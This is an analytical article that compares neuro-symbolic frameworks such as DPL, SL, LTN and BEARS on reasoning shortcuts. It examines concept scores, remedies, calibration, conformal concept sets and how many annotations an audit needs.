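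Small differences between methods may be due to the random seeds. On a three-bit MNLogic task, the ontology-prior paper reports concept F1 scores of 0.775 for DPL, 0.776 for SPL and 0.780 for its own method, all with standard deviations above 0.2. With ten runs, each average is uncertain by about 0.07, so the differences are too small to rank these methods reliably. HardPC had by far the smallest standard deviation on this task, 0.004, but also the lowest score, 0.520. On the six-concept driving task, the paper used the same ten seeds for every method and compared the results seed by seed. Its method led by only 0.032, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.009 to 0.053, excludes zero.

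Readers also need to know how the displayed runs were chosen. The confusion matrices in the 2023 paper come from the runs with the highest label F1, whose concepts may not be typical. For LTN with both reconstruction and entropy penalties, the matrix shows odd digits classified correctly and even digits misclassified, which would give a concept F1 of about 50%. The average over ten runs was 38.1%, with a deviation of 16.7 points, so some of the other runs must have been considerably worse.

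Training more models helps only if someone can identify the good ones. If one run in ten learns the right concepts, developers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of getting at least one such model. They can't pick it out by label score if all the models fit the labels equally well. Disagreement between the runs can at least be a sign that the labels don't determine the concepts, and developers can check for it without concept annotations.

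## How do concept scores compare across frameworks?

Bortolotti and colleagues ran the widest comparison so far, training five kinds of model on three tasks from their benchmark suite. Three of the models are DPL, LTN and a CBM. The other two predict labels without explicit concepts, so the researchers extracted concepts from them with TCAV. One is an ordinary neural network, and the other is a small network that takes its input from CLIP, a model OpenAI pretrained to match images with captions.

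They trained each model from ten random seeds and chose its settings by macro F1 on validation data. This was probably label F1, the usual choice, although the paper doesn't specify.

### Five models on three tasks

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DPL | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| | LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| | CBM | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| | Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
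| | CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| | LTN | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| | CBM | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| | Ordinary network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | DPL | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| | LTN | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| | CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| | Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

No model has a concept F1 above 0.61 on any task. The CBM scores highest on all three, but it is the only model trained on concept annotations.

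The same concept F1 can mean different things on different tasks. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, guessing at random among ten digits would give about 0.10. DPL scores lower because it learns a shortcut that systematically maps digits to the wrong values.

Kand-Logic has only three shapes and three colours, so random guessing would give about 0.33 if the researchers scored shape and colour separately. LTN, the ordinary network and CLIP all score between 0.32 and 0.35. CLIP's extracted concepts are therefore no better than guesses, even though it predicts the labels almost perfectly. DPL's score of 0.25 is worse than guessing, probably because it merges different shapes or colours into one. A model that merged them completely, giving every object the same shape and colour, would score 0.17.

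On SDD-OIA, the F1 score depends on how common each concept is. If a concept occurs in 30% of scenes, a model that always predicts it scores 0.46. Four of the five models score between 0.43 and 0.49, which is hard to interpret without knowing the concept frequencies.

### Label scores too low for a shortcut

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that all three tasks induced reasoning shortcuts in all the models, which is a broader claim than the label scores support. A shortcut fits the labels as well as possible, but only 6 of the 15 label averages are above 0.85.

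The CBM on Kand-Logic is the clearest exception. Its label F1 of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 it would get by always giving the same answer, if both answers are equally common. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low score to its linear label layer, which can only add up separate contributions from each concept. Whether three objects have the same colour depends on how their colours combine, and a linear layer can't compute this even from perfect concepts.

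However, a linear layer can add digits. For digits a and b, it can give each possible sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is highest when s = a + b. This may be why the CBM does much better on MNAdd-EvenOdd, with a label F1 of 0.89. Its label scores on these two tasks differ by 53 points largely because of what its last layer can compute, so those scores are poor evidence about its concepts.

LTN, the ordinary network and CLIP also failed to learn the MNAdd-EvenOdd labels well, with label scores from 0.57 to 0.66. Their low concept scores could come from poor training as easily as from a shortcut.

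On SDD-OIA, DPL and LTN have label scores of 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on full concept annotations, which would help show whether these scores are close to the best possible on these images or well below it. The ordinary network averages 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.18, about what nine runs at 0.99 and one at 0.39 would give.

High label scores don't establish a reasoning shortcut in the ordinary network or CLIP either, because reasoning shortcuts aren't well defined for models without explicit rules, as Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge. DPL on MNAdd-EvenOdd is therefore the strongest evidence of a shortcut in the table. DPL on Kand-Logic is weaker evidence because its label F1 has a deviation of 0.15 and some runs probably didn't learn the task.

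A smaller experiment on MNMath has the same problem. Each model had to decide whether two equations between handwritten digits were true, one with sums and one with products. The CBM and the ordinary network both averaged a label accuracy of 0.75 and a label F1 of 0.67 over five runs. A model would get exactly these scores if it were always right about one equation and always gave the same answer for the other, provided that answer was right half the time. The CBM's digit accuracy of 22% and the ordinary network's 10% may therefore come from models that learned only half of the task.

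### What else differs between the models

The models compared also differ in ways other than framework, including the CBM's annotations. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the CBM had 100 annotated examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. If it read those four digits perfectly and got every other digit wrong, its concept F1 would be 0.40. It scored 0.44, so the annotations could account for nearly all of its lead.

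The same annotations could help DPL more than the CBM because DPL's fixed addition rule links the digits to each other. A DPL model that reads 4 and 9 correctly and gets every sum right must also read the other eight digits correctly. The CBM has no such rule, so it can learn a label layer that predicts the right sums from wrong digits. On Kand-Logic, the CBM had 20 annotated examples for red, squares and circles. On SDD-OIA, it had about 700 for nine of the 21 concepts.

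The models also received different inputs. On Kand-Logic, the researchers cut out each object and gave DPL, LTN and the CBM one object at a time, but gave the ordinary network and CLIP whole images. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DPL, LTN and the CBM processed each digit separately, while the ordinary network and CLIP processed both digits together, which allows far more wrong mappings.

Some models were also trained with an entropy penalty to spread out their concept predictions. DPL and LTN both had this penalty on MNAdd-EvenOdd, but only LTN had it on Kand-Logic, where LTN's collapse is 0.00 and DPL's is 0.69. The penalty is a more likely cause of this difference than LTN's fuzzy logic, because it acts almost directly on collapse.

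The models also differed in pretraining. On SDD-OIA, DPL, LTN and the CBM started from an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the ordinary network started from scratch. CLIP had been trained on far more images than any of them, which may be why its label F1 fell the least under the new emergency rule, from 0.90 to 0.81.

TCAV affects the concept scores of the ordinary network and CLIP. Bortolotti and colleagues say in the main text that noise from TCAV partly explains why these models show little collapse, but they warn in the appendix that TCAV can make collapse look higher than it is. Because the error could be in either direction, readers can't simply correct for it.

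### Three frameworks with the same remedies

The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues are a fairer comparison of DPL, SL and LTN. All three used the same type of digit reader on the even-or-odd sums and processed one digit at a time. The researchers combined each framework with three remedies. One was an entropy penalty, another made the network reconstruct the images from its concepts, and the third was to annotate the digits 4 and 9. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, in per cent:

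| Remedies | DPL labels | DPL concepts | SL labels | SL concepts | LTN labels | LTN concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Annotations | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
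| Reconstruction, annotations | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy, annotations | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The three frameworks have equally bad concepts without remedies, but their ranking with remedies depends on which ones the researchers chose. SL has by far the best concepts with reconstruction and annotations, and by far the worst with entropy and annotations. Testing only one of these combinations would have given a misleading idea of which framework is best.

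In theory, annotations of 4 and 9 alone should rule out every shortcut on this task, because each shortcut shifts the even digits, the odd digits or both, and a model that reads 4 and 9 correctly can make neither shift. Yet DPL with these annotations had a concept F1 of 0.1%, and its confusion matrix shows that it misread the 4s and 9s too. Since it failed to fit the annotations, its errors came from training and not from any ambiguity left in the task.

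Perhaps DPL settled on a few digits early and the annotations were too weak to change this. An entropy penalty discourages using only a few digits, which would explain why the two remedies work so well together.

The researchers tuned the remedies separately for each framework, so the remedies also differed in strength. For LTN, they found that annotations interfered with learning the rule, so they set the annotation weight to only 0.01 when using annotations alone or with reconstruction. LTN's concept scores of 0.2% in those two rows are therefore weak evidence that LTN can't benefit from annotations.

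### SL's separate label layer

Marconato and colleagues suggest that SL responds differently because it predicts labels with a separate neural layer. DPL computes the label probability directly from the digit probabilities, so digits that don't add up to the right sum make the label wrong. In SL, a small network with 50 hidden units turns the digit outputs into a label. This network can learn to output the right sum even when the digits don't add up to it, and only the semantic loss penalises the mismatch.

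Annotations alone raise SL's concept F1 to only 21.5%, possibly because SL's label layer can output the correct sum even when SL misreads a digit. The confusion matrix shows that SL reads 4 and 9 correctly but still misreads the other digits, and two correct digits out of ten would give an F1 of about 20%. When SL sees a 4 and a 6, it may read the 4 correctly and the 6 incorrectly, so the digits it reads no longer add up to 10. DPL would then get the label wrong, but SL's label layer can still output 10. Such a solution breaks the addition rule, so it isn't a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense.

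The label scores fit this explanation. SL's label F1 stays between 99.3% and 99.6% in all eight rows, while the other two frameworks' scores vary by more than 20 points. The pattern is similar for the sums in MNIST-AddMul, the task with only three digit pairs. All three frameworks had a concept F1 of zero there, but SL's label F1 was 99.5%, compared with 68.1% for DPL and 67.4% for LTN.

Marconato and colleagues present the label layer only as the probable cause. A direct test would add up SL's predicted digits with a program and compare the sums with SL's labels. If the program got many more sums wrong than the label layer did, the layer would be compensating for digits that break the rule.

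### One labelled image per concept

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested the same three frameworks with prototype networks, which classify an image by how close its internal representation is to those of labelled examples. The researchers used ten labelled images for MNAdd-EvenOdd and nine for Kand-Logic. As a control, they pretrained ordinary concept extractors on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies. These are the average concept F1 scores over ten runs:

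| Task | Framework | No annotations | Ordinary extractor with labelled images | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DPL | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | SL | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| | LTN | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| | SL | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | LTN | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper's introduction cites DPL's improvement from 4% to 96% on the digits and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic. These figures compare a model that has no labelled images with one that does, so they overstate the effect of the prototypes. On the digits, DPL gains 51 points from the labelled images and their altered copies, and the prototypes add 41. On Kand-Logic, the labelled images account for 66 points of the 69-point gain.

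With prototypes, the three frameworks' concept scores are within 4 points of each other on both tasks. SL had the worst concepts in 2023 with entropy and annotations, but with prototypes it has the best on MNAdd-EvenOdd. On these tasks, the choice of framework matters much less than how the model uses a few labelled examples.

Ten images is also far fewer than the 2023 annotations, which *Right for the Right Reasons* describes as labels for every training example with a 4 or a 9. Half of the 16 training pairs contain one of these digits, and each pair has 420 examples, which gives 3,360 annotated digits. But these cover only two digit values, while the ten images cover all of them.

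On Kand-Logic, DPL's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one randomly chosen concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none. A comparison between methods should therefore report which concepts had annotations as well as how many annotations there were.

### Soft grounding and added sums

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled image per concept but applies the rule differently during training. For an even-or-odd pair labelled 10, the method takes candidates from the nine digit pairs with that sum, such as (2,8) and (3,7). It gives more weight to candidates whose digits look most like the labelled images, then trains the network towards the weighted average.

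Its digit accuracy on the even-or-odd task is 96%, compared with 27% for an older soft-grounding method that uses no labelled images. On small Sudoku boards, digit accuracy rises from 32% to 99%. These gains again combine the effects of a new method and new annotations. The 27% shouldn't be compared directly with DPL's concept F1 of 4%, because it is an accuracy and because the paper describes its even-or-odd test pairs as mixing even with odd digits.

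The comparison with SL plus prototypes is more informative because both methods use the same labelled images. The new method matches or exceeds it on concept accuracy and needs up to 50% less training time per epoch. The similar concept scores suggest that prototypes matter more for concept quality than the choice of loss used to enforce the rule.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* is harder to compare with these methods because it adds sums to MNAdd-Half that remove the task's shortcuts. DPL's digit accuracy is about 43% on the original four sums, so only results on those sums are comparable with it.

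### Do the baselines match?

When a new method is better than DPL, readers need to know whether its DPL baseline works as well as earlier versions did. The table shows the concept F1 of models without concept annotations in the 2023 experiments, the 2024 benchmark suite and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025):

| Task | Model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DPL | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
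| | SL | 0.002 | not tested | 0.04 |
| | LTN | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kand-Logic | DPL | not tested | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | LTN | not tested | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| BDD-OIA | DPL | 0.39 | not tested | 0.08 |

On MNAdd-EvenOdd, all the concept scores are close to zero, so the low baselines there are believable. The label scores are less consistent. LTN's label F1 fell from 98% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, while DPL's rose from 85% to 94%. The entropy penalty in the 2024 experiments may explain both changes, since in 2023 it raised DPL's label F1 and lowered LTN's. But it doesn't explain why LTN's concept F1 was only 5% in 2024, since the penalty alone raised it to 54% in 2023.

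*Right for the Right Reasons* also repeated the 2023 remedies. With entropy and annotations, concept F1 was 0.96 for DPL, 0.31 for SL and 0.98 for LTN, the same ranking as in 2023. SL has therefore responded weakly to this combination in both sets of runs. The paper says that DPL and LTN needed all three remedies to match prototypes, but in its results entropy and annotations were enough.

On Kand-Logic, the 2024 and 2025 baselines agree for DPL but not for LTN, whose collapse was 0.00 in 2024 and 0.64 in 2025. The entropy penalty is again a likely reason for the difference, although the 2025 version also used separate networks for shape and colour.

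The largest mismatch is on BDD-OIA, where DPL's concept F1 was 39% in 2023 and 8% in 2025. The 2023 version predicted all 21 concepts with one network, while the 2025 version used a separate network for each. The two papers may also have averaged F1 differently. Adding prototypes, using 126 scenes with full concept annotations, doubled the 2025 score to 16%, which is still less than half of what DPL scored in 2023 without any concept annotations.

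The 2023 experiments also suggest that the choice of framework matters little on real photographs once annotations are available. DPL with concept annotations and an entropy penalty had a concept F1 of 61.7%, while a CBM variant with a learned label layer and some extra unannotated concepts had 62.1%. The CBM variant's label F1 was also slightly higher (70.8% against 68.3%).

The BDD-OIA annotations add to the uncertainty. *Right for the Right Reasons* shows two scenes with pedestrians crossing the road. The annotators marked a pedestrian in the scene where the car stopped for the people, but not in the one where it stopped for a red light. A model that correctly detects the pedestrians in the red-light scene loses points, whatever framework it uses.

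## What can be checked with few or no concept annotations?

Scoring all 21 concepts on BDD-OIA's 4,572 test images takes about 96,000 human judgements, and most real tasks have no concept annotations. Without annotations, developers can still count the mappings that fit their rules, test the labels on new combinations, or compare trained models with each other. A few well-chosen annotations can then resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

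### Comparing runs that fit the labels

The simplest check is to train several models from different seeds, keep those that fit the labels, and compare their concept predictions on the same images. If two models classify an image of a 2 as different digits, at least one is wrong. If both still predict the labels correctly, the labels were not enough to determine the digit.

Here, a model fits the labels only if applying the rules to its predicted concepts gives the right label. SL's separate label layer can output the right sum for digits that don't add up to it, so two SL models may disagree about the digits only because one breaks the rule. Ordinary mistakes also cause some disagreement, so the evidence is strong only when the models disagree much more often than they get labels wrong.

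To turn disagreement into a number, researchers average the models' concept probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. If one model is certain of "2" and another of "4", the average gives each digit a probability of one half, and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If both are certain of the same digit, it is 0. For n models with probabilities pᵢ and average p̄, the entropy splits into two parts:

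$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first part is the models' own uncertainty, which a smudged image can raise even if all the models agree. The second part measures how far each model is from the average, and only this part is evidence that the labels do not determine a concept. Computing it for each concept can show which concepts are affected. Marconato and colleagues expect models to disagree about pedestrians and red lights in the driving task but to agree about green lights.

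Suppose that in the two-sum example, two runs each pick one of the 60 fitting mappings at random:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| They disagree on all four digits | 75% |
| They disagree only on 4 and 5 | 15% |
| They disagree only on 2 and 3 | 8.3% |
| They agree on every digit | 1.7% |

Comparing the runs reveals the ambiguity 59 times out of 60. In the remaining case the runs share a mapping, but it is wrong with probability 59/60, the same as for a single run, so their agreement is not evidence that the digits are right.

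Real runs agree more often than this because training is more likely to produce some mappings than others. SL repeatedly learned the same wrong mapping for the sums in MNIST-AddMul, so comparing those runs would not have revealed the error. If each run has a 95% chance of learning a particular shortcut, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent runs will all learn it.

Disagreement between training runs also limits their average concept accuracy. At most one reading of an image can be right, so the average accuracy of the runs can't exceed the average share of runs that choose the most popular reading. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models on the XOR of two handwritten bits. All 20 learned the labels, but 11 swapped 0 and 1. A developer could conclude from the 11–9 split alone that average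 bit accuracy was at most 55%, though it was actually 45% because the majority was wrong.

### Why one model's confidence isn't enough

Identifying ambiguous concepts would take less computation if a single model were enough. On the XOR task, such a model would assign (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of one half each when the two input bits differ.

Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this, because they predict each concept independently given the image. If such a model gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1, each of the four pairs gets a probability of 25%, and the label is right only half the time. It can fit the labels only by putting its probability on one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that independent models can express the right uncertainty only in rare cases, such as when the rule ignores a concept. High confidence from a single DPL model is therefore not evidence against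 a shortcut.

They also trained a network with one output for each pair of bits, using a loss that favours equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label. On XOR, it learned to split the probability evenly between those pairs and still got 99.7% of the labels right. Its uncertainty was less useful on a second task, where the label is 0 only if both bits are 1. A network that used the same bit reader for both images got 99.9% of the bits right on this task, so the labels were informative enough. The network with joint outputs got only 75.7% right, because nothing in its design made it read the two images in the same way. High uncertainty can therefore come from the choice of network and loss, even when another network could learn the concepts from the same labels.

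### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. To measure this for concepts, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Here |B_b| is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number of predictions. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 60 of them right, that bin has a gap of 0.3.

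Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, so computing it for concepts requires concept annotations, and a small sample tends to overstate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model is 50% confident in every prediction, samples of 50 annotations will give an average ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Fifty annotations are therefore too few to distinguish an ECE of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

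### BEARS and the search for disagreement

Independent runs may all learn the same shortcut, so in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train an ensemble to disagree on concepts. BEARS adds concept extractors one at a time and trains them without concept annotations. Each new extractor must fit the labels, and the training objective rewards concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average. They used 5 extractors for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.

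The table gives the concept ECE on MNAdd-Half, in per cent:

| Method | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64 | 64 | 69 |
| BEARS | 37 | 38 | 36 |

The ordinary ensembles hardly helped, as one would expect if their members mostly shared a shortcut. BEARS can fail in the same way, since its members tended to converge on one shortcut when the bonus was too small. When the bonus was too large, some members fitted the labels poorly. BEARS also left DPL's concept accuracy at about 43%, though it made the model less confident in its digit predictions.

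BEARS was uncertain about every digit value except 0. Its uncertainty about the output "1" is justified, even though the labels determine how to read an image of a 1. One of the task's two shortcuts reads 3 as 1, so the output "1" could come from an image of either digit.

The ECE figures are strange. A model that reads 43% of digits correctly and is completely certain of every prediction has an ECE of 57%. To reach 69%, DPL would have to be about 72% confident in the digits it reads correctly and 100% confident in the ones it misreads, which seems unlikely.

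In their paper on NeSyDM, van Krieken and colleagues report bugs in the code that computed the BDD-OIA figures. The original paper reported that BEARS lowered DPL's concept ECE from 84% to 58%, but the corrected figures are 39% and 16%. The improvement is about the same size, but both values are much lower. The corrections also lowered DPL's concept F1 from 34% to 10%. The same kind of bug may explain the mismatch between DPL's 2023 and 2025 concept scores on this dataset.

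On MNAdd-Half, the version of NeSyDM that favours readings compatible with the label had a concept ECE of 4.6%, compared with 36.8% for BEARS with DPL. On even-or-odd addition, the figures were 2.6% and 28.8%. Only the other version of NeSyDM has a published result on BDD-OIA, and BEARS did slightly better there, at 16.0% against 18.9%.

Uncertainty can also help developers decide what to annotate. On Kand-Logic, Marconato and colleagues started with ten annotated red squares and then repeatedly requested annotations for the ten objects with the highest concept entropy. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing objects by a single DPL model's entropy worked no better than choosing them at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75% in both cases.

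### A model that learned nothing

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf found that a useless model can have nearly ideal uncertainty scores. Their task was to predict the XOR of two concepts, whether one handwritten digit was odd and whether another was. Swapping odd and even for both digits leaves the labels unchanged, so a model should be 50% sure that each digit is odd.

Their own method achieves this by averaging one trained model's probabilities over all the renamings of the concepts that leave the labels unchanged. They compared it with an independent model trained towards equal probabilities for all concept pairs that fit the label:

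| | Averaged model | Model that learned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ECE | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Concept entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Label accuracy | 0.970 | 0.501 |

The second model gave every digit a 50% chance of being odd. Because odd and even digits are about equally common, it was right about half the time, so its confidence matched its accuracy. Its entropy was also the highest possible for a yes-or-no concept. Only label accuracy distinguished the two models, so uncertainty scores can't be interpreted without it.

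The averaging method can also go wrong if someone gives it the wrong renamings. In the task that sorts the digits 0 to 5 into three groups, treating all six digits as interchangeable gave an ECE of 0.022 on the ambiguous digits but cut label accuracy from 99.6% to 47.8%. Even with the right renamings, the method outputs 50% for a run that happened to learn odd and even correctly. Its uncertainty reflects what the rules leave open, so it can't be used to find the runs that learned the concepts correctly.

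ECE is also erratic for small ensembles. Two ordinary ensembles of ten models on the XOR task had ECEs of 0.589 and 0.005. A 6–4 split in favour of the wrong reading would explain the first, since the ensemble would be about 60% confident and always wrong. An even split would explain the second. The entropy of the averaged predictions would be almost the same in both cases (0.67 and 0.69), so entropy is the steadier measure of disagreement here.

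### Conformal concept sets

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to build sets of plausible concept values that contain the true value with a guaranteed frequency, such as 90%. It needs annotated calibration examples. For each one, researchers compute a score that is high when the model gave the true value a low probability. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score, and the set for a new image contains every value whose score is at or below that threshold.

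*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* introduces CoCoCo, which builds a set of labels and a set of complete concept vectors. It then removes any concept vector that doesn't lead to a label in the label set, and any label that no remaining concept vector supports. The paper evaluates the resulting sets on coverage (how often the set contains the truth), size and consistency with the rules.

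The table shows concept sets for DPL, with a 90% target for the initial sets. An earlier method uses the rules to revise only the labels, so its concept sets show what CoCoCo starts from. DPL was trained with concept annotations on every task except even-or-odd addition.

| Task | Coverage of DPL's single prediction | Size before revision | Coverage before | Size with CoCoCo | Coverage with CoCoCo |
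|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 5.3 | 91% | 2.9 | 83% |
| Object photographs | 43% | 6.3 | 92% | 5.9 | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.1 | 90% | 53.5 | 83% |
| Even-or-odd addition | 13% | 100 | 100% | 12.1 | 90% |

On even-or-odd addition, the initial set contained all 100 pairs of digits because DPL's digit predictions were too unreliable for the method to exclude any. CoCoCo's revised set contained only 12 pairs, but these were all the pairs that add up to one of the predicted sums, so the reduction came entirely from the labels and the addition rule. The set's size before revision is therefore a better measure of the concept extractor.

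If the rules are correct and complete, CoCoCo guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − β, where α and β are the error rates allowed for the initial label and concept sets. If both are 10%, the guarantee is 80%. In the object photographs, some classes share the same concepts, so the rules can't always recover the label. The guarantee for labels falls to 62% on these photographs, although the observed coverage was 89%.

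The guarantee also holds only on average, over images like those in the calibration set. It does not cover new conditions, and a method could meet a 90% target while missing every pedestrian if only 2% of images contain one.

More concepts require more annotations. The standard construction splits a total error rate of 10% across 21 concepts, which leaves less than 0.5% for each. With fewer than 209 annotated examples per concept, no finite threshold can meet that target, so every set has to contain both "present" and "absent". The paper offers a variant that avoids splitting the error rate, and it also lets users limit the size of the sets. On the chest X-rays, with limits of two labels and five concept vectors, the concept sets averaged 3.6 vectors and contained the true vector 89% of the time.

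### How many images does an audit need?

Developers who want a direct estimate of a concept's error rate can annotate a random sample. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n images is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. The table shows how many images it takes to establish that the error rate is below a given limit:

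| Errors found | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers are for one concept. To establish a 5% limit for each of 21 concepts, with 95% confidence in all of them together, developers need 118 images with no errors.

A random sample works badly for rare concepts. If 2% of images contain a pedestrian, there is a 30% chance that 59 random images contain none, and a detector that never finds pedestrians would then pass the audit. To put an upper limit on the share of pedestrians the detector misses, developers need 59 images that contain one, and they would have to go through about 2,950 random images to collect them. Searching for images with pedestrians takes much less work, as long as the search doesn't rely on the detector under audit.

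Detecting a shortcut can take far fewer annotations than estimating an error rate. In the two-sum example, if a model gets both sums right and reads each digit consistently, one annotated image of a 2 and one of a 4 are enough to check for a shortcut. If the model reads both images correctly, it must also read 3 and 5 correctly to get the sums right. A few images per digit would be safer, since even a good model sometimes misreads one. The labelled images that *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses in training could also serve as a check on models trained without them.

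Images on which runs disagree are the best ones to annotate for finding errors, but they give a poor estimate of how common errors are. Developers who annotate only these images will overestimate the error rate on disputed concepts and miss any mistakes that all the runs share.

### Annotations from a foundation model

Developers can also use a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, to label whether each photograph contains a pedestrian. This makes it affordable to annotate a whole test set, but the resulting score then measures agreement with the foundation model. If 10% of the foundation model's labels are wrong, a perfect concept extractor will score 90%, and an extractor that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100%.

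A foundation model with a 10% error rate can still be a good enough annotator to detect a shortcut. Suppose an extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights, and is tested on photographs that contain exactly one of the two. The foundation model would contradict the extractor's output for "pedestrian" on about 90% of the photographs, compared with 10% for a correct extractor. With five photographs and independent errors, the majority would point to the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time. Showing that an extractor's error rate is below 1% is harder, because the foundation model's own mistakes would outnumber the extractor's.

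A human audit of the foundation model gives its error rate on the task, and developers can reuse that result for every extractor they test. It is harder to establish that the foundation model and the extractor make errors independently. Both may miss pedestrians who are far away or partly hidden, and comparing their answers won't reveal those cases. Some of the human annotations therefore have to come from images on which the two models agree.
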